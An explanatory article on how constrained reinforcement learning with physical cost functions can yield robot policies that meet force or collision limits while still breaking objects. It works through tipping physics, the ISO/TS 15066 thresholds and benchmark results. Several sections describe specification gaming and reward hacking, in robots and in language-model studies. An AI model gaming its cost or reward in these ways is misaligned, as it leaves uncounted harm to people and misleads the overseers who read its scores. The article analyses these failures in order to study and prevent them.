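# Robot policies that satisfy physical cost functions while still causing harm

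## What is a physical cost function, and how is a robot policy trained to meet it?

A physical cost function assigns a number to each moment or each whole run of a robot's behaviour. Engineers intend the number to represent physical harm. Typical cost functions count collisions, measure contact forces or check whether objects have moved. Training software uses them to steer a robot away from breaking things while it learns a task.

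A robot can cause harm even when its cost function gives a low score. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from behind a tall glass bottle, and its cost function penalizes any contact force above 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg load. As the robot reaches past the bottle, its forearm leans softly on the neck, and the bottle tips over and breaks. The contact force stays far below 200 newtons, so the robot fetches the cup at a cost of zero. The broken bottle is an uncounted harm, meaning damage or injury that the cost function scores as zero or too low.

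### Policies, rewards and costs

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next movement from its sensor readings, and today it is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting position to success, failure or a time limit. In reinforcement learning, the policy runs for many episodes, mostly in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the network to collect more reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, but the algorithm tries to keep it low.

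Many of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and a written instruction to movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA as a conditional probability distribution. The model assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far, sometimes including its own joint positions. An action may be a single motor command or a short sequence of them. Most VLAs learn by imitation, so training raises the probability of the actions that an expert took in recorded demonstrations.

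Imitation learning does not use a physical cost function. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that the VLAs they tested had learned to minimise errors in their actions or end positions. Their training objectives had no term for contact force, the tilt of a held object or the movement of bystander objects (those the task does not require the robot to move). If a VLA is trained with a physical cost at all, the cost is usually added in a later round of reinforcement learning.

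### The constrained problem

The usual way to bring in a cost is constrained reinforcement learning. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects in an average episode, C(π) for the total cost that it runs up, and b for the cost limit, the largest expected total cost that the engineers will accept. The problem is then:

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ b

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out this problem with any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, and treats a policy as feasible if it meets every limit. The reward and cost totals normally discount later steps slightly, by a factor such as 0.99 per step. Feasible policies are compared only by reward, so a policy gains nothing by reducing a cost further below its limit.

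A simpler method would subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for VLAs, rejects this option, arguing that the result depends heavily on a hand-picked weight and that a run that breaks the cost budget can still score higher overall if its reward is high enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support for this in *SafeVLA*, which compared several fixed weights with an adjustable one. No fixed weight that kept the cost within the limit reached as high a success rate as the adjustable weight.

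The adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and it works like a price on cost. Training alternates between two moves. The algorithm first improves the policy on the combined score

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − b)

and then it resets the price:

new λ = old λ + α × (C(π) − b), with λ never below zero

Here α is a small step size. While the policy exceeds its limit, the bracket is positive and the penalty weight rises, so training increasingly discourages high-cost behaviour. Once the policy is under the limit, the penalty weight gradually falls and reward has more influence again.

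The settings in *SafeVLA* are enough for a worked step. Zhang and colleagues started λ at 0.001, with a step size of 0.035, and set the limit at 20% of the cost of an earlier policy that had learned from task reward alone. For the task of finding an object in a house, that cost was 11.5982, so b is about 2.32. The model from which they began averaged 13.504 in their tests. If the first training estimate came out at the same figure, the update would be

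0.001 + 0.035 × (13.504 − 2.32) ≈ 0.392

One unit of cost now cancels about 0.39 units of reward, up from 0.001 just before. The finished policy's average cost was 1.854, which is below the limit, so each update at that level would lower λ by about 0.016.

During training, λ often oscillates and the cost swings above and below its limit, so many of the intermediate policies violate it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that this happens because λ adds up past excesses and therefore responds late. Their remedy makes λ also respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. In the *SafeVLA* experiments the swings were mild, and the cost usually fell below the limit within about a million training steps and stayed there.

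*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists half a dozen other algorithms for the same problem and describes them all as maximising return under a budget on expected cost. Whichever one the engineers choose, its only information about harm comes from the cost function. A better algorithm would not have saved the bottle in the fetching scene, because the measured cost was already zero.

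### What goes into a cost

Published cost functions differ a good deal, but most include a sensed quantity, a list of bodies or objects, a threshold, and a rule for adding up the cost. Somebody has to choose each of these, and each choice can leave out some harms.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated training tasks, uses some of the simplest sensed quantities in its cost functions. A robot incurs a cost when it touches a pillar, enters a marked hazard area, moves too fast, or touches or displaces a vase that stands for something fragile. The rules that Fan and colleagues wrote, mainly to test policies, use contact force, the displacement of bystander objects, the tilt of a held object and the torque in the robot's joints. A displacement cost would have registered the falling bottle.

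The simulator also limits the choice of cost, because a cost can't use a quantity that isn't computed. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) notes that most simulators do not measure damage, and introduces a plug-in that estimates it for each object from forces, temperatures and contact with liquids. The plug-in runs in OmniGibson and RoboCasa, but the heat and liquid parts work only in OmniGibson, which tracks both. In RoboCasa, the plug-in would record no damage to a plastic toy on a hot hob.

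A force cost penalizes only some contacts. The gripper has to touch the cup, and the bottle has to rest on the table, so penalizing every contact would make the task impossible. Engineers select monitored contacts, the pairs of bodies whose contact counts toward the cost, and ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, penalize five kinds of situation, including collisions in tight corners and damage to clustered fragile items.

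Exemptions have a similar effect. Fan and colleagues switch off their tilt rule when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack, because the bottle has to be tilted to fit. But their rules apply to whole episodes, so in a task with several stages the exemption also covers stages in which tilting would be a fault. They accept some missed violations in order to avoid false alarms. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for cases where robots complete an instruction unsafely, argues more broadly that neither generic collision counts nor a small set of forbidden object pairs can reliably capture such cases.

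A force ceiling is a contact force, in newtons, above which the cost function adds a penalty. Fan and colleagues set theirs at 200 newtons, a figure they took from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Its limits are for contact with the human body, so they don't show how much force an egg or a wine glass can withstand. The other thresholds are 5 mm of displacement for a bystander object, 15° of tilt for a held one, and 87 newton-metres of torque. The torque threshold is the rated limit of the robot arm's four larger joints. The wrist joints are rated for only 12 newton-metres, so a policy could load them to several times their limit without exceeding the threshold.

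The position of the line matters a lot. Fan and colleagues scored the same recorded episodes again with different force ceilings and left everything else alone:

| Force ceiling | Episodes that break no rule, tabletop tasks (LIBERO) | Episodes that break no rule, kitchen tasks (RoboCasa-365) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

The robots' movements were identical in all three rows, so an absolute rate of "safe" episodes means little without its thresholds. The ranking of policies changed less than the rates did.

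*SafeVLA* uses a binary cost. Most violations add 1 for each step on which they occur, and a violation that unfolds over several steps adds 1 at its end. A binary rule ignores severity, so with a force ceiling of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons adds as much as one of 500. Duration, however, can count for too much. Fan and colleagues found that in the tabletop tasks a typical force violation lasted one control step, a twentieth of a second, while a bystander object pushed out of place by the robot typically stayed there for 42 steps. Adding 1 per step would give the displaced object 42 times the cost of the force violation. Their severity score counts only the worst moment of an episode, which solves that problem but treats one hard knock and ten equally hard knocks alike.

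Balaji and colleagues come closer to damage itself. Every object starts with a health of 100. At each step the plug-in combines the contact forces on the object into a single load, giving separate weights to sudden impacts and to steady squeezing, and then subtracts

damage = Λ × max(load − E, 0)

where E is the load that the object can take unharmed and Λ sets how fast it deteriorates beyond that. Fragile objects get a low E and a high Λ. Take an egg with an E of 20 newtons and a Λ of 0.5 (invented values): a load of 60 newtons for one step removes 20 points of health, and a load of 19 newtons removes nothing, however long it lasts. This is a much better cost than a collision count, but it still depends on someone having chosen E and Λ well for each object.

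### What it means to satisfy a cost

A policy satisfies a cost when its expected total cost is at or below the limit. That is a weaker statement than it sounds.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem, in which the limit applies to the total cost per episode, averaged over episodes. With a limit of 2.32, a policy could have zero cost in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 40 in each of the other five and still pass, because its average would be 2.0. Zhang and colleagues report that their trained policy had no episodes with a cost above 10, though the constraint did not require this. They list measures that give more weight to the worst outcomes as future work.

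The limit is also rarely zero. The finished *SafeVLA* policy met its limit on the object-finding task while averaging almost two units of cost per episode. The limit was a fifth of an earlier policy's cost, so meeting it shows a large improvement on that policy but does not correspond to any particular number of broken objects.

Zhang and colleagues averaged costs in simulation. They trained the policy in a simulator with 150,000 computer-generated interiors and tested it in simulated houses it had not seen. They also ran a pick-up task on a physical robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they regard extensive physical trials as a necessary next step. A policy that satisfies a cost function in simulation may not satisfy it in a real kitchen.

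The guarantee covers only the quantity that the engineers wrote down. In their results, for example, Fan and colleagues use "safety" to mean compliance with the rules that apply to a task, and they do not present it as certified physical safety.

A robot can satisfy a physical cost function and still cause harm in four main ways. It can topple, crush or wear out an object with forces below the cost function's limit. It can cause damage through a contact, or to an object, that the cost function doesn't cover. The simulator can miscalculate a contact, so that a movement that would break a real object produces little or no force in simulation. Finally, training a policy to reduce the harms that the cost function measures can lead it to cause unmeasured harms that it would not otherwise have caused.

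## When has a policy gamed its cost, and when was the harm merely not measured?

A robot that satisfies its cost function may still break a bottle for three reasons. First, the cost limit may allow some breakages. Second, the cost function may not count that kind of breakage, and the robot would have broken the bottle even without the cost function. Third, training against the cost may have pushed the policy towards a way of breaking bottles that the cost function doesn't count. Only the third is gaming, in which training leads a policy to lower its measured cost through behaviour that leaves harm unchanged or increases it.

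The distinction matters when choosing a fix. A tighter cost limit reduces the harm that the cost function measures, but not the harm it omits. It can also make gaming worse because it adds to the training pressure.

### Harm that the limit permits

For object-finding, Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of a reward-only policy's cost, which permits an average of about 2.3 counted violations per episode. They describe the 20% as an empirical choice that follows common practice and avoids an arbitrary absolute number. They also tried limits of 10% and 50%, or about 1.2 and 5.8 violations. Stricter limits produced lower costs, though the strictest may have slightly reduced the success rate.

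A relative limit depends on how high the earlier policy's cost was. On the task of finding and picking up an object, the reward-only policy averaged a cost of 43.4 in tests, so a limit of one fifth of that would allow almost nine violations per episode.

The limit also doesn't restrict the mix of violations, because the training method adds all five kinds into one total. Of the finished policy's average cost of 1.77, collisions with objects that had dropped out of the camera's view made up 1.09 and damage to fragile collections only 0.025. A policy with the same total cost, all of it from damage to fragile collections, would satisfy the limit equally well.

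### Harm that was there before the cost

A policy can also learn harmful behaviour before anyone applies a cost. If the people who recorded the demonstrations often brushed against bottles, a policy that imitates them will probably do the same. Adding a collision cost that omits bottles would neither create nor remove this behaviour.

Most of the evidence on current robot policies is about harm that training didn't measure. Fan and colleagues ran 24 released policies on their usual tasks and scored the recordings afterwards. More than a third of the successful kitchen runs broke at least one safety rule. But these policies had not trained against the rules, so they could not have learned to evade them. The results show that success rates don't capture a lot of the harm, but they can't show that a cost function produced any of it.

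### Harm that training selects

Suppose the robot that fetches a cup from behind a bottle now incurs a cost of 1 for any contact above its force ceiling. It can detour around the bottle, which is slow and so earns less reward. It can also knock the bottle over at speed, which exceeds the ceiling, or push it over slowly with a force below the ceiling. These numbers are invented, and a harm of 1 means one broken bottle.

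| Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast knock | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow push | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Without a cost, the fast knock is the best policy. A cost limit of zero rules out the knock, and the slow push gets more reward than the detour, so training moves the policy from the knock to the push. The cost falls from 1 to 0, but the robot still breaks a bottle in every episode. If the slow push also drags a wine glass off the table, the constraint doubles the harm from 1 to 2.

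The penalty weight λ explains why training ends up at the push. With a limit of zero, the combined score is reward minus λ times cost, so the knock scores 1.0 − λ and the push scores 0.9. The push scores higher than the knock once λ passes 0.1, but the detour does so only once λ passes 0.4. Evading the cost therefore takes a quarter of the penalty weight needed to avoid the harm.

If the cost function also assigns a cost of 1 to the slow push, the detour is the only behaviour within the limit, and the best policy takes it for a reward of 0.6 and no harm. If the engineers then relax the limit to 0.5, the best policy takes the detour in half its episodes and the fast knock in the other half, for an average harm of 0.5. The engineers have permitted that harm, since the cost function counts all of it.

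A similar repair worked in a small simulation in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026). A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor reading covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a cost for covering dirt and for still carrying it when the episode ended. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

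In this case the robot had gamed a reward, and the cost was the repair. It worked because the cost equals the gap between the sensor's score and the real result:

sensor score gained = dirt delivered + cost

For the new agent, the figures were 3 = 2 + 1, because it was still carrying one piece of dirt at the end. If a designer caps the cost at K in every episode, the dirt delivered can never fall more than K below the sensor score. But Osei could write such a cost only because the grid offers just two ways to cheat and both were known. The cost also may not explain the whole improvement, because the new agent trained for 800 episodes rather than 500 and the method added demonstrations of honest delivery to its training data.

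### How to test for gaming

Examining the finished policy is not enough to tell whether it gamed its cost, because two policies can behave the same way and differ only in how they were trained. One may have learned the slow push from demonstrations, while constrained training moved the other from the knock to the push. Both have zero cost and break a bottle every time.

A test for gaming therefore needs a held-out harm measure, meaning a measure of damage that played no part in training, and three policies to apply it to:

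1. the policy before constrained training
2. the same policy after further training on task reward alone
3. the same policy after equally long training on task reward with the cost

The reward-only policy serves as a control. Further reinforcement learning can make a robot faster and rougher, or simply more competent, and a before-and-after comparison alone would attribute those changes to the cost. The evidence suggests gaming if the policy trained with the cost has a lower measured cost than both the starting policy and the reward-only policy, but causes at least as much total harm because its uncounted harm is higher. If uncounted harm is the same for all three policies, the cost function merely failed to measure it.

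Recording counted and uncounted harm separately helps show when a policy replaces some counted breakages with uncounted ones. A single total would not show this, because total harm can fall even while it happens.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking using the before-and-after comparison. They start with a base policy and a proxy, a stand-in reward that correlates with the true reward while the base policy is acting. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Requiring correlation excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

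Their threshold is stricter than the definition of gaming used here. If the true reward is simply the absence of harm, moving from the fast knock to a slow push with a harm of 1 would not count as hacking, because the fast knock also has a harm of 1. Moving to a slow push with a harm of 2 would count.

For robots, the nearest thing to the full test is an additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They asked GPT-4, a language model, to look for unsafe behaviour in recorded runs, and chose five new categories from what it found. Then they scored the imitation-trained policy from which they had started, a policy trained further on task reward alone, and their own policy trained with the cost. Three of the categories show why the control matters:

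| Average violations per episode | Starting policy | Reward-only training | Training with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects knocked down | 1.333 | 0.679 | 0.185 |
| Collisions with walls | 1.910 | 0.210 | 0.025 |
| Erratic movement | 4.328 | 5.362 | 0.240 |

Reward-only training had already removed most of the wall collisions and about half of the falls, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the cost's effect. Still, training with the cost did better in all three categories, and nothing in these results suggests that the policy gamed the cost.

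The test was easy to pass, though, because the original cost function already caught more than 95% of the violations in each new category, including 96.7% of the fallen objects. A policy that games its cost causes harm that the cost function misses, and this experiment measured very little of that harm.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising a proxy typically improves the true objective at first, then makes it worse once the correlation between them breaks down. A test halfway through training could miss gaming that appears later, so it makes sense to measure harm at several points.

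### What the theory of hackable rewards implies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition of the problem for rewards. Write J₁ and J₂ for the average totals that a policy collects under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

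In words, switching from π to π′ improves the score on one function and worsens it on the other. The paper's example is a robot with three rooms to clean, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two.

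Their main theorem shows, discouragingly, that if a robot can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same score. Restricting the robot to a finite set of policies makes other unhackable pairs possible.

Much of this applies to costs, because a cost total has the same mathematical form as a reward total. Suppose the two functions are low cost and low harm, and the slow push has a harm of 1. Among the three behaviours alone, the pair is unhackable, since no switch lowers the cost and raises the harm. The pair becomes hackable if we also allow a policy that tosses a coin between the detour and the knock. That policy averages a cost of 0.5 and a harm of 0.5, so switching from it to the slow push lowers the cost to 0 and raises the harm to 1. By the theorem, any cost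 function forms a hackable pair with harm unless it ranks all policies exactly as harm does or gives them all the same cost.

The definition fits constraints less well, because it compares cost with harm and leaves out the task reward. No two of the three pure behaviours formed a hackable pair, but constrained training still produced the slow push, because it had the same cost as the detour and earned more reward. Two policies can also form a hackable pair when both are well within the limit. A lower cost brings no benefit there, so the difference in cost does not affect which policy training selects.

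For a fixed λ, the theory applies directly, because reward minus λ times cost is itself a reward function. Suppose the true objective is reward minus harm. The slow push then scores higher than the detour on the training objective (0.9 versus 0.6) but lower on the true objective (−0.1 versus 0.6).

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, which a robot arm does not have. They list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward.

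Laidlaw and colleagues are less hopeful about that alternative, arguing that it moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Singha (2026) likewise points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard training method, assumes the constraints are correct. A limit removes the policy's incentive to drive an imperfect cost to an extreme, but the task reward still pushes the policy towards whatever the cost function leaves out.

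### Do more capable policies game more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic attempt to answer this question. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They varied the size of the policy network and, in some tasks, the training time, the precision of actions or the quality of observations.

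In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the change was sudden. In one case, the agent controlled a car that had to join a motorway, and it was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast and left the passengers stuck.

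One of the nine faulty rewards measured traffic speed only near the junction, much as a force cost may measure only some contacts. Hacking also occurred when the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated. So if a cost tracks damage in ordinary robot behaviour, engineers can't assume that it will still do so after training.

The trend didn't hold in the Atari game, where larger networks generally did better on both rewards, although some agents exploited a simulator bug that held their plane still.

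Laidlaw and colleagues later returned to three of these simulations. In the traffic task, the true reward was −2.28 thousand for the base policy, −57.38 thousand after training on the faulty reward, and −0.93 thousand after training on the true reward. These results confirmed the hacking, but the researchers did not set out to test whether hacking grows with capability.

Tests on language models have since given mixed answers:

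- *SpecBench* (2026) compared the scores of coding agents on visible tests with their scores on held-out ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but it never reached zero.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems. The results could not rule out that hacking was simply moving to harder tasks.
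- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models that work with images and text. Even a model with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models differ in training and design as well as size. It does cite a more controlled comparison within one family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this difference suggestive, and it fits the idea that training pressure matters more than size alone.

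Pan and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a warning that greater capability can make hacking worse, and no longer as a general law that it does. None of the language-model tests involved a robot or a limit on physical cost.

### Does gaming require intent?

One objection to the word "gaming" is that it implies a policy understands its cost function and means to cheat it. A network that maps camera images to arm movements may have no notion of a cost. On this view, it is fairer to say that the engineers wrote a poor cost function.

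The engineers did write a poor cost, but the training process can exploit it without the robot understanding anything. Suppose the policy uses the fast knock in 90% of episodes and the slow push and the detour in 5% each, and λ is 0.5. The combined scores are 0.5 for the knock, 0.9 for the push and 0.6 for the detour, so the average is 0.525. A typical algorithm makes actions more likely if they lead to above-average scores. The push is 0.375 above the average and the detour only 0.075, so the push gains most. As the push becomes more common, it raises the average, and once the average passes 0.6, the detour starts to become less likely.

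Published definitions of gaming mostly avoid the question of intent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for instance, describes specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, several of which fit that description. It extends an earlier collection about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate designs and keep the ones that score best. Skalse and colleagues mention one such case, in which an electronic circuit that clearly had no intent to cheat was supposed to produce its own oscillation but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

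Some language models appear to represent the system that scores them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could predict what a flawed evaluator would accept. The smallest model barely could, and it rarely exploited the evaluator. But the model that predicted best, a version of Llama 3, exploited it less often than the other instruction-tuned models did, so a model that is better at predicting an evaluator doesn't always exploit it more.

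Intent could matter for what happens after someone fixes the cost function. A policy that represented its cost function might search for a new loophole in an unfamiliar kitchen without further training. A policy that has only learned to push bottles slowly will keep doing so until more training changes its behaviour, and that training may select another harm that the cost function doesn't measure.

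## How can a robot knock an object over without exceeding a force limit?

Knocking over a household object takes very little force, because the robot only has to tilt it past its balance point and gravity does the rest. A push of less than one newton is enough to topple an ordinary bottle, and the force limit that Fan and colleagues use is 200 newtons.

### Tipping and sliding

Suppose a robot pushes horizontally on an upright object with force F at height h above the table. The object has mass m, a flat base of width w, and weight m × g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

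To tip over, the object has to pivot about the far edge of its base. The push has a turning effect, or torque, of F × h about that edge. The weight acts through the middle of the base, half a width from the edge, so it turns the object back with a torque of m × g × w/2. The object starts to tip when the push has the larger torque:

F > m g w / (2h)

The object may slide first. It does so when the push exceeds the greatest friction the table can supply, which is μ m g, where μ is the coefficient of friction between base and table. If the push builds up slowly, the object tips or slides according to which takes less force. Setting the tipping force below the sliding force cancels the weight and leaves a condition on height alone:

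h > w / (2μ)

A 0.5 kg bottle, 25 cm tall with a base 7 cm wide, stands on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4. It tips only if the robot pushes it at a point more than 8.75 cm above the table.

| Height of push | Force to tip | Force to slide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 3.43 N | 1.96 N | slides |
| 12.5 cm | 1.37 N | 1.96 N | tips |
| 20 cm | 0.86 N | 1.96 N | tips |
| 25 cm | 0.69 N | 1.96 N | tips |

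A forearm reaching over a table tends to touch a bottle near the neck, where a push tips it most easily. On a wet counter with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same bottle would slide under a push of about half a newton and would not tip, no matter how high it was pushed.

For a push at a height of 20 cm, the 200-newton limit is about 233 times the force needed to tip the bottle. A bottle of the same shape would have to weigh about 117 kg before tipping it slowly would exceed the limit.

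### Gravity does most of the damage

A bottle that has just started to tilt will rock back if the robot withdraws. It falls once its centre of mass has passed over the pivot edge. If the centre of mass is halfway up the bottle, it starts 12.5 cm above the table and 3.5 cm inside the edge, so the bottle balances at a tilt of about 16°. Reaching that tilt raises the centre of mass by about 5 mm, which takes 0.024 joules of work, and moves the robot's contact point about 5.5 cm.

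The force needed to keep tilting the bottle is greatest at the start and decreases to zero at the balance point, so a force reading gives no warning that the bottle is about to fall.

As the bottle falls from its balance point, its centre of mass drops to about 3.5 cm above the table, releasing about 0.47 joules, roughly twenty times the work the robot did. The glass breaks when the bottle hits the table, so a cost function that measures only the robot's own contacts would record a gentle push but not the impact.

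### Why moving slowly helps the robot but not the bottle

When a moving arm meets a stationary bottle, the force briefly spikes. If the contact behaves like a stiff spring, the peak is roughly

peak force = v × √(k × M)

where v is the speed of the arm, k is the stiffness of the contact, and M is the effective mass of arm and bottle together at the point of contact. Suppose k is 160,000 newtons per metre and M is 0.25 kg. These values are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy, because the square root comes to 200. At 1 metre per second the peak is 200 newtons, at 10 cm per second it is 20 newtons, and at 2 cm per second it is 4 newtons.

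Slowing the arm from 1 metre per second to 2 cm per second cuts the peak force to a fiftieth. But the bottle still falls if the arm travels 5.5 cm while touching its neck, which now takes almost three seconds.

A force ceiling can even rate a harmless movement as worse than a harmful one. If the arm taps the bottle at 10 cm per second and stops at once, the force peaks at 20 newtons, but the tap transfers at most about 0.006 joules. That is a quarter of the work needed to topple the bottle, so it rocks and settles. A steady push at 2 cm per second peaks at 4 newtons and topples it. A cost function with a ceiling of 10 newtons would penalise the harmless tap but not the push that breaks the bottle.

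Training against a force cost is likely to make a policy hit the bottle more slowly instead of going around it. A policy that hits the bottle at 1.2 metres per second would produce a peak force of 240 newtons, and it could get under a 200-newton ceiling by slowing to 0.9 metres per second. The bottle would still fall, but the movement would take hardly any longer, so the policy would lose almost no reward. Going around the bottle would take more time. The slow push in the earlier example lost a tenth of the reward, but with a ceiling this high the loss could be much smaller.

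### Edges, grips and levers

Pushing the bottle at a height of 5 cm makes it slide, which is harmless in the middle of a table. Near the edge of a counter 90 cm high, the same push of about 2 newtons can push it off. It hits the floor at about 4.2 metres per second with 4.4 joules of energy, more than nine times the energy released when it topples on the spot.

Robots also need to slide objects towards an edge as part of normal household tasks. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eight robotics experts to review 500 recordings of a policy doing simulated household tasks. Failed grasps were the most common type of error. Many involved books and other flat objects, which the robot has to slide to the edge of a surface before it can get its fingers underneath. Sliding the object a few centimetres too far takes the same force and makes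 it fall, so no force limit can prevent the fall and still allow the useful slide.

Crushing is different because the robot itself applies the damaging force. To lift an object between two fingers, a robot has to press with each finger at a force of at least m g / (2μ), or about 0.74 newtons for a 60 g egg and a friction coefficient of 0.4. Suppose the shell cracks at 20 newtons, again an invented figure. A grip of 30 newtons would break the egg but go unpenalized, just like a safe grip of 1 newton, because both are far below 200 newtons. Fan and colleagues list an alternative threshold of 50 newtons for fragile objects, but it applies to a held object pressed against furniture, and their main results use 200 newtons for that case too.

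Damage also depends on the area and duration of contact. A force of 50 newtons spread over a soft pad of 4 square centimetres gives a pressure of 125 kilopascals. The same force on a hard corner of 4 square millimetres gives a hundred times as much. A peak-force cost is the same in both cases. It is also the same whether a squeeze lasts a tenth of a second or a minute, although the longer squeeze would do more damage to a ripe peach.

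Leverage can also make a moderate force damaging. If a robot pushes with 50 newtons on the free end of a cabinet door 60 cm wide, in a direction the hinges don't turn, the hinges have to withstand a torque of 30 newton-metres. Fan and colleagues tried adding a limit on contact torque to catch this kind of prying and twisting. Between 4.0% and 6.5% of episodes exceeded the limit, depending on which of three policies they scored, and most of those episodes had not broken the existing rules. They left the limit out of their safety scores because the threshold of 87 newton-metres came from the data sheet for the robot's joints, and they could find no good reason to apply it to contact with a drawer or a door.

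### Where the 200-newton ceiling comes from

The 200-newton force limit has a similar problem, because it comes from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which sets limits for contact with people. The specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, although it notes that its principles can be useful in other areas of robotics.

The specification for collaborative robots bases its contact limits on pain. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, describe a table that divides the body into 29 parts and sets the maximum load for each at the onset of pain. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 subjects to find the load at which pain begins.

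The limits in the table vary by body part, so no single number can represent them all. Robotiq, a gripper manufacturer, lists 140 newtons as the recommended maximum for contact with a finger. A robot that pressed on a finger with 180 newtons would exceed that maximum but still satisfy a 200-newton limit.

The specification also distinguishes between quasi-static and transient contact. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that in quasi-static contact the robot clamps a body part, while in transient contact it pushes one that can move aside. The specification allows higher forces in transient contact, and Fan and colleagues use its factor of two for such contact to set 400 newtons as the point at which they consider a force violation severe.

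Being free to move makes a push less dangerous for a person but more dangerous for a tall bottle, which can topple and break. A bottle wedged between a wall and a heavy pan would survive a push that would topple one standing alone.

The specification limits pressure as well as force. According to IBF Solutions, the pressure limits are particularly important for sharp-edged contacts, while the force limits are usually relevant for contacts over a large area. A cost function that includes only the force limits omits the pressure limits that would help with a hard corner.

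ISO confirmed the 2016 text in 2022 and still lists it as current, but marks it for revision. Much of its content has already moved to the main safety standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes how that standard absorbed the requirements for collaborative robots, and IBF Solutions notes that Part 2 now contains the force and pressure limits. Work on a successor to the 2016 specification began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The successor's title refers to "biomechanical thresholds", so it too concerns the human body.

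A limit of 200 newtons can still be a reasonable choice for a benchmark. Fan and colleagues wanted thresholds that they had not tuned to the policies under test, and they describe theirs as stand-ins for simulation, which can be recalibrated. But a score based on this limit does not show that a robot handles objects gently.

### What the simulated episodes show

The same benchmark shows how poorly force can predict displacement. One of its task sets, LIBERO-Spatial, has ten tabletop tasks in which a robot arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as next to a box of cookies or on top of a small dish. Fan and colleagues ran each policy for 200 episodes.

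π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, exceeded 200 newtons in 1.0% of episodes but moved a bystander object by more than 5 mm in 23.5%. For Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, the figures were 2.0% and 25.5%. These were the two policies that disturbed objects most often, but all 18 policies tested on these tasks broke the displacement rule more often than the force rule. Their rates ranged from 7.0% to 25.5% for displacement and from zero to 6.0% for force.

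The force rule in these tests was also broader than most because it used the highest force across all the contacts that the benchmark recorded, including contacts between two objects that the robot was not touching. Fan and colleagues point out that sensors mounted on a physical robot's arm could not register these object-to-object contacts.

The task success rate did not reveal the problem, because π0.5 completed 99% of its episodes and nearly all of its displacement violations happened in successful ones.

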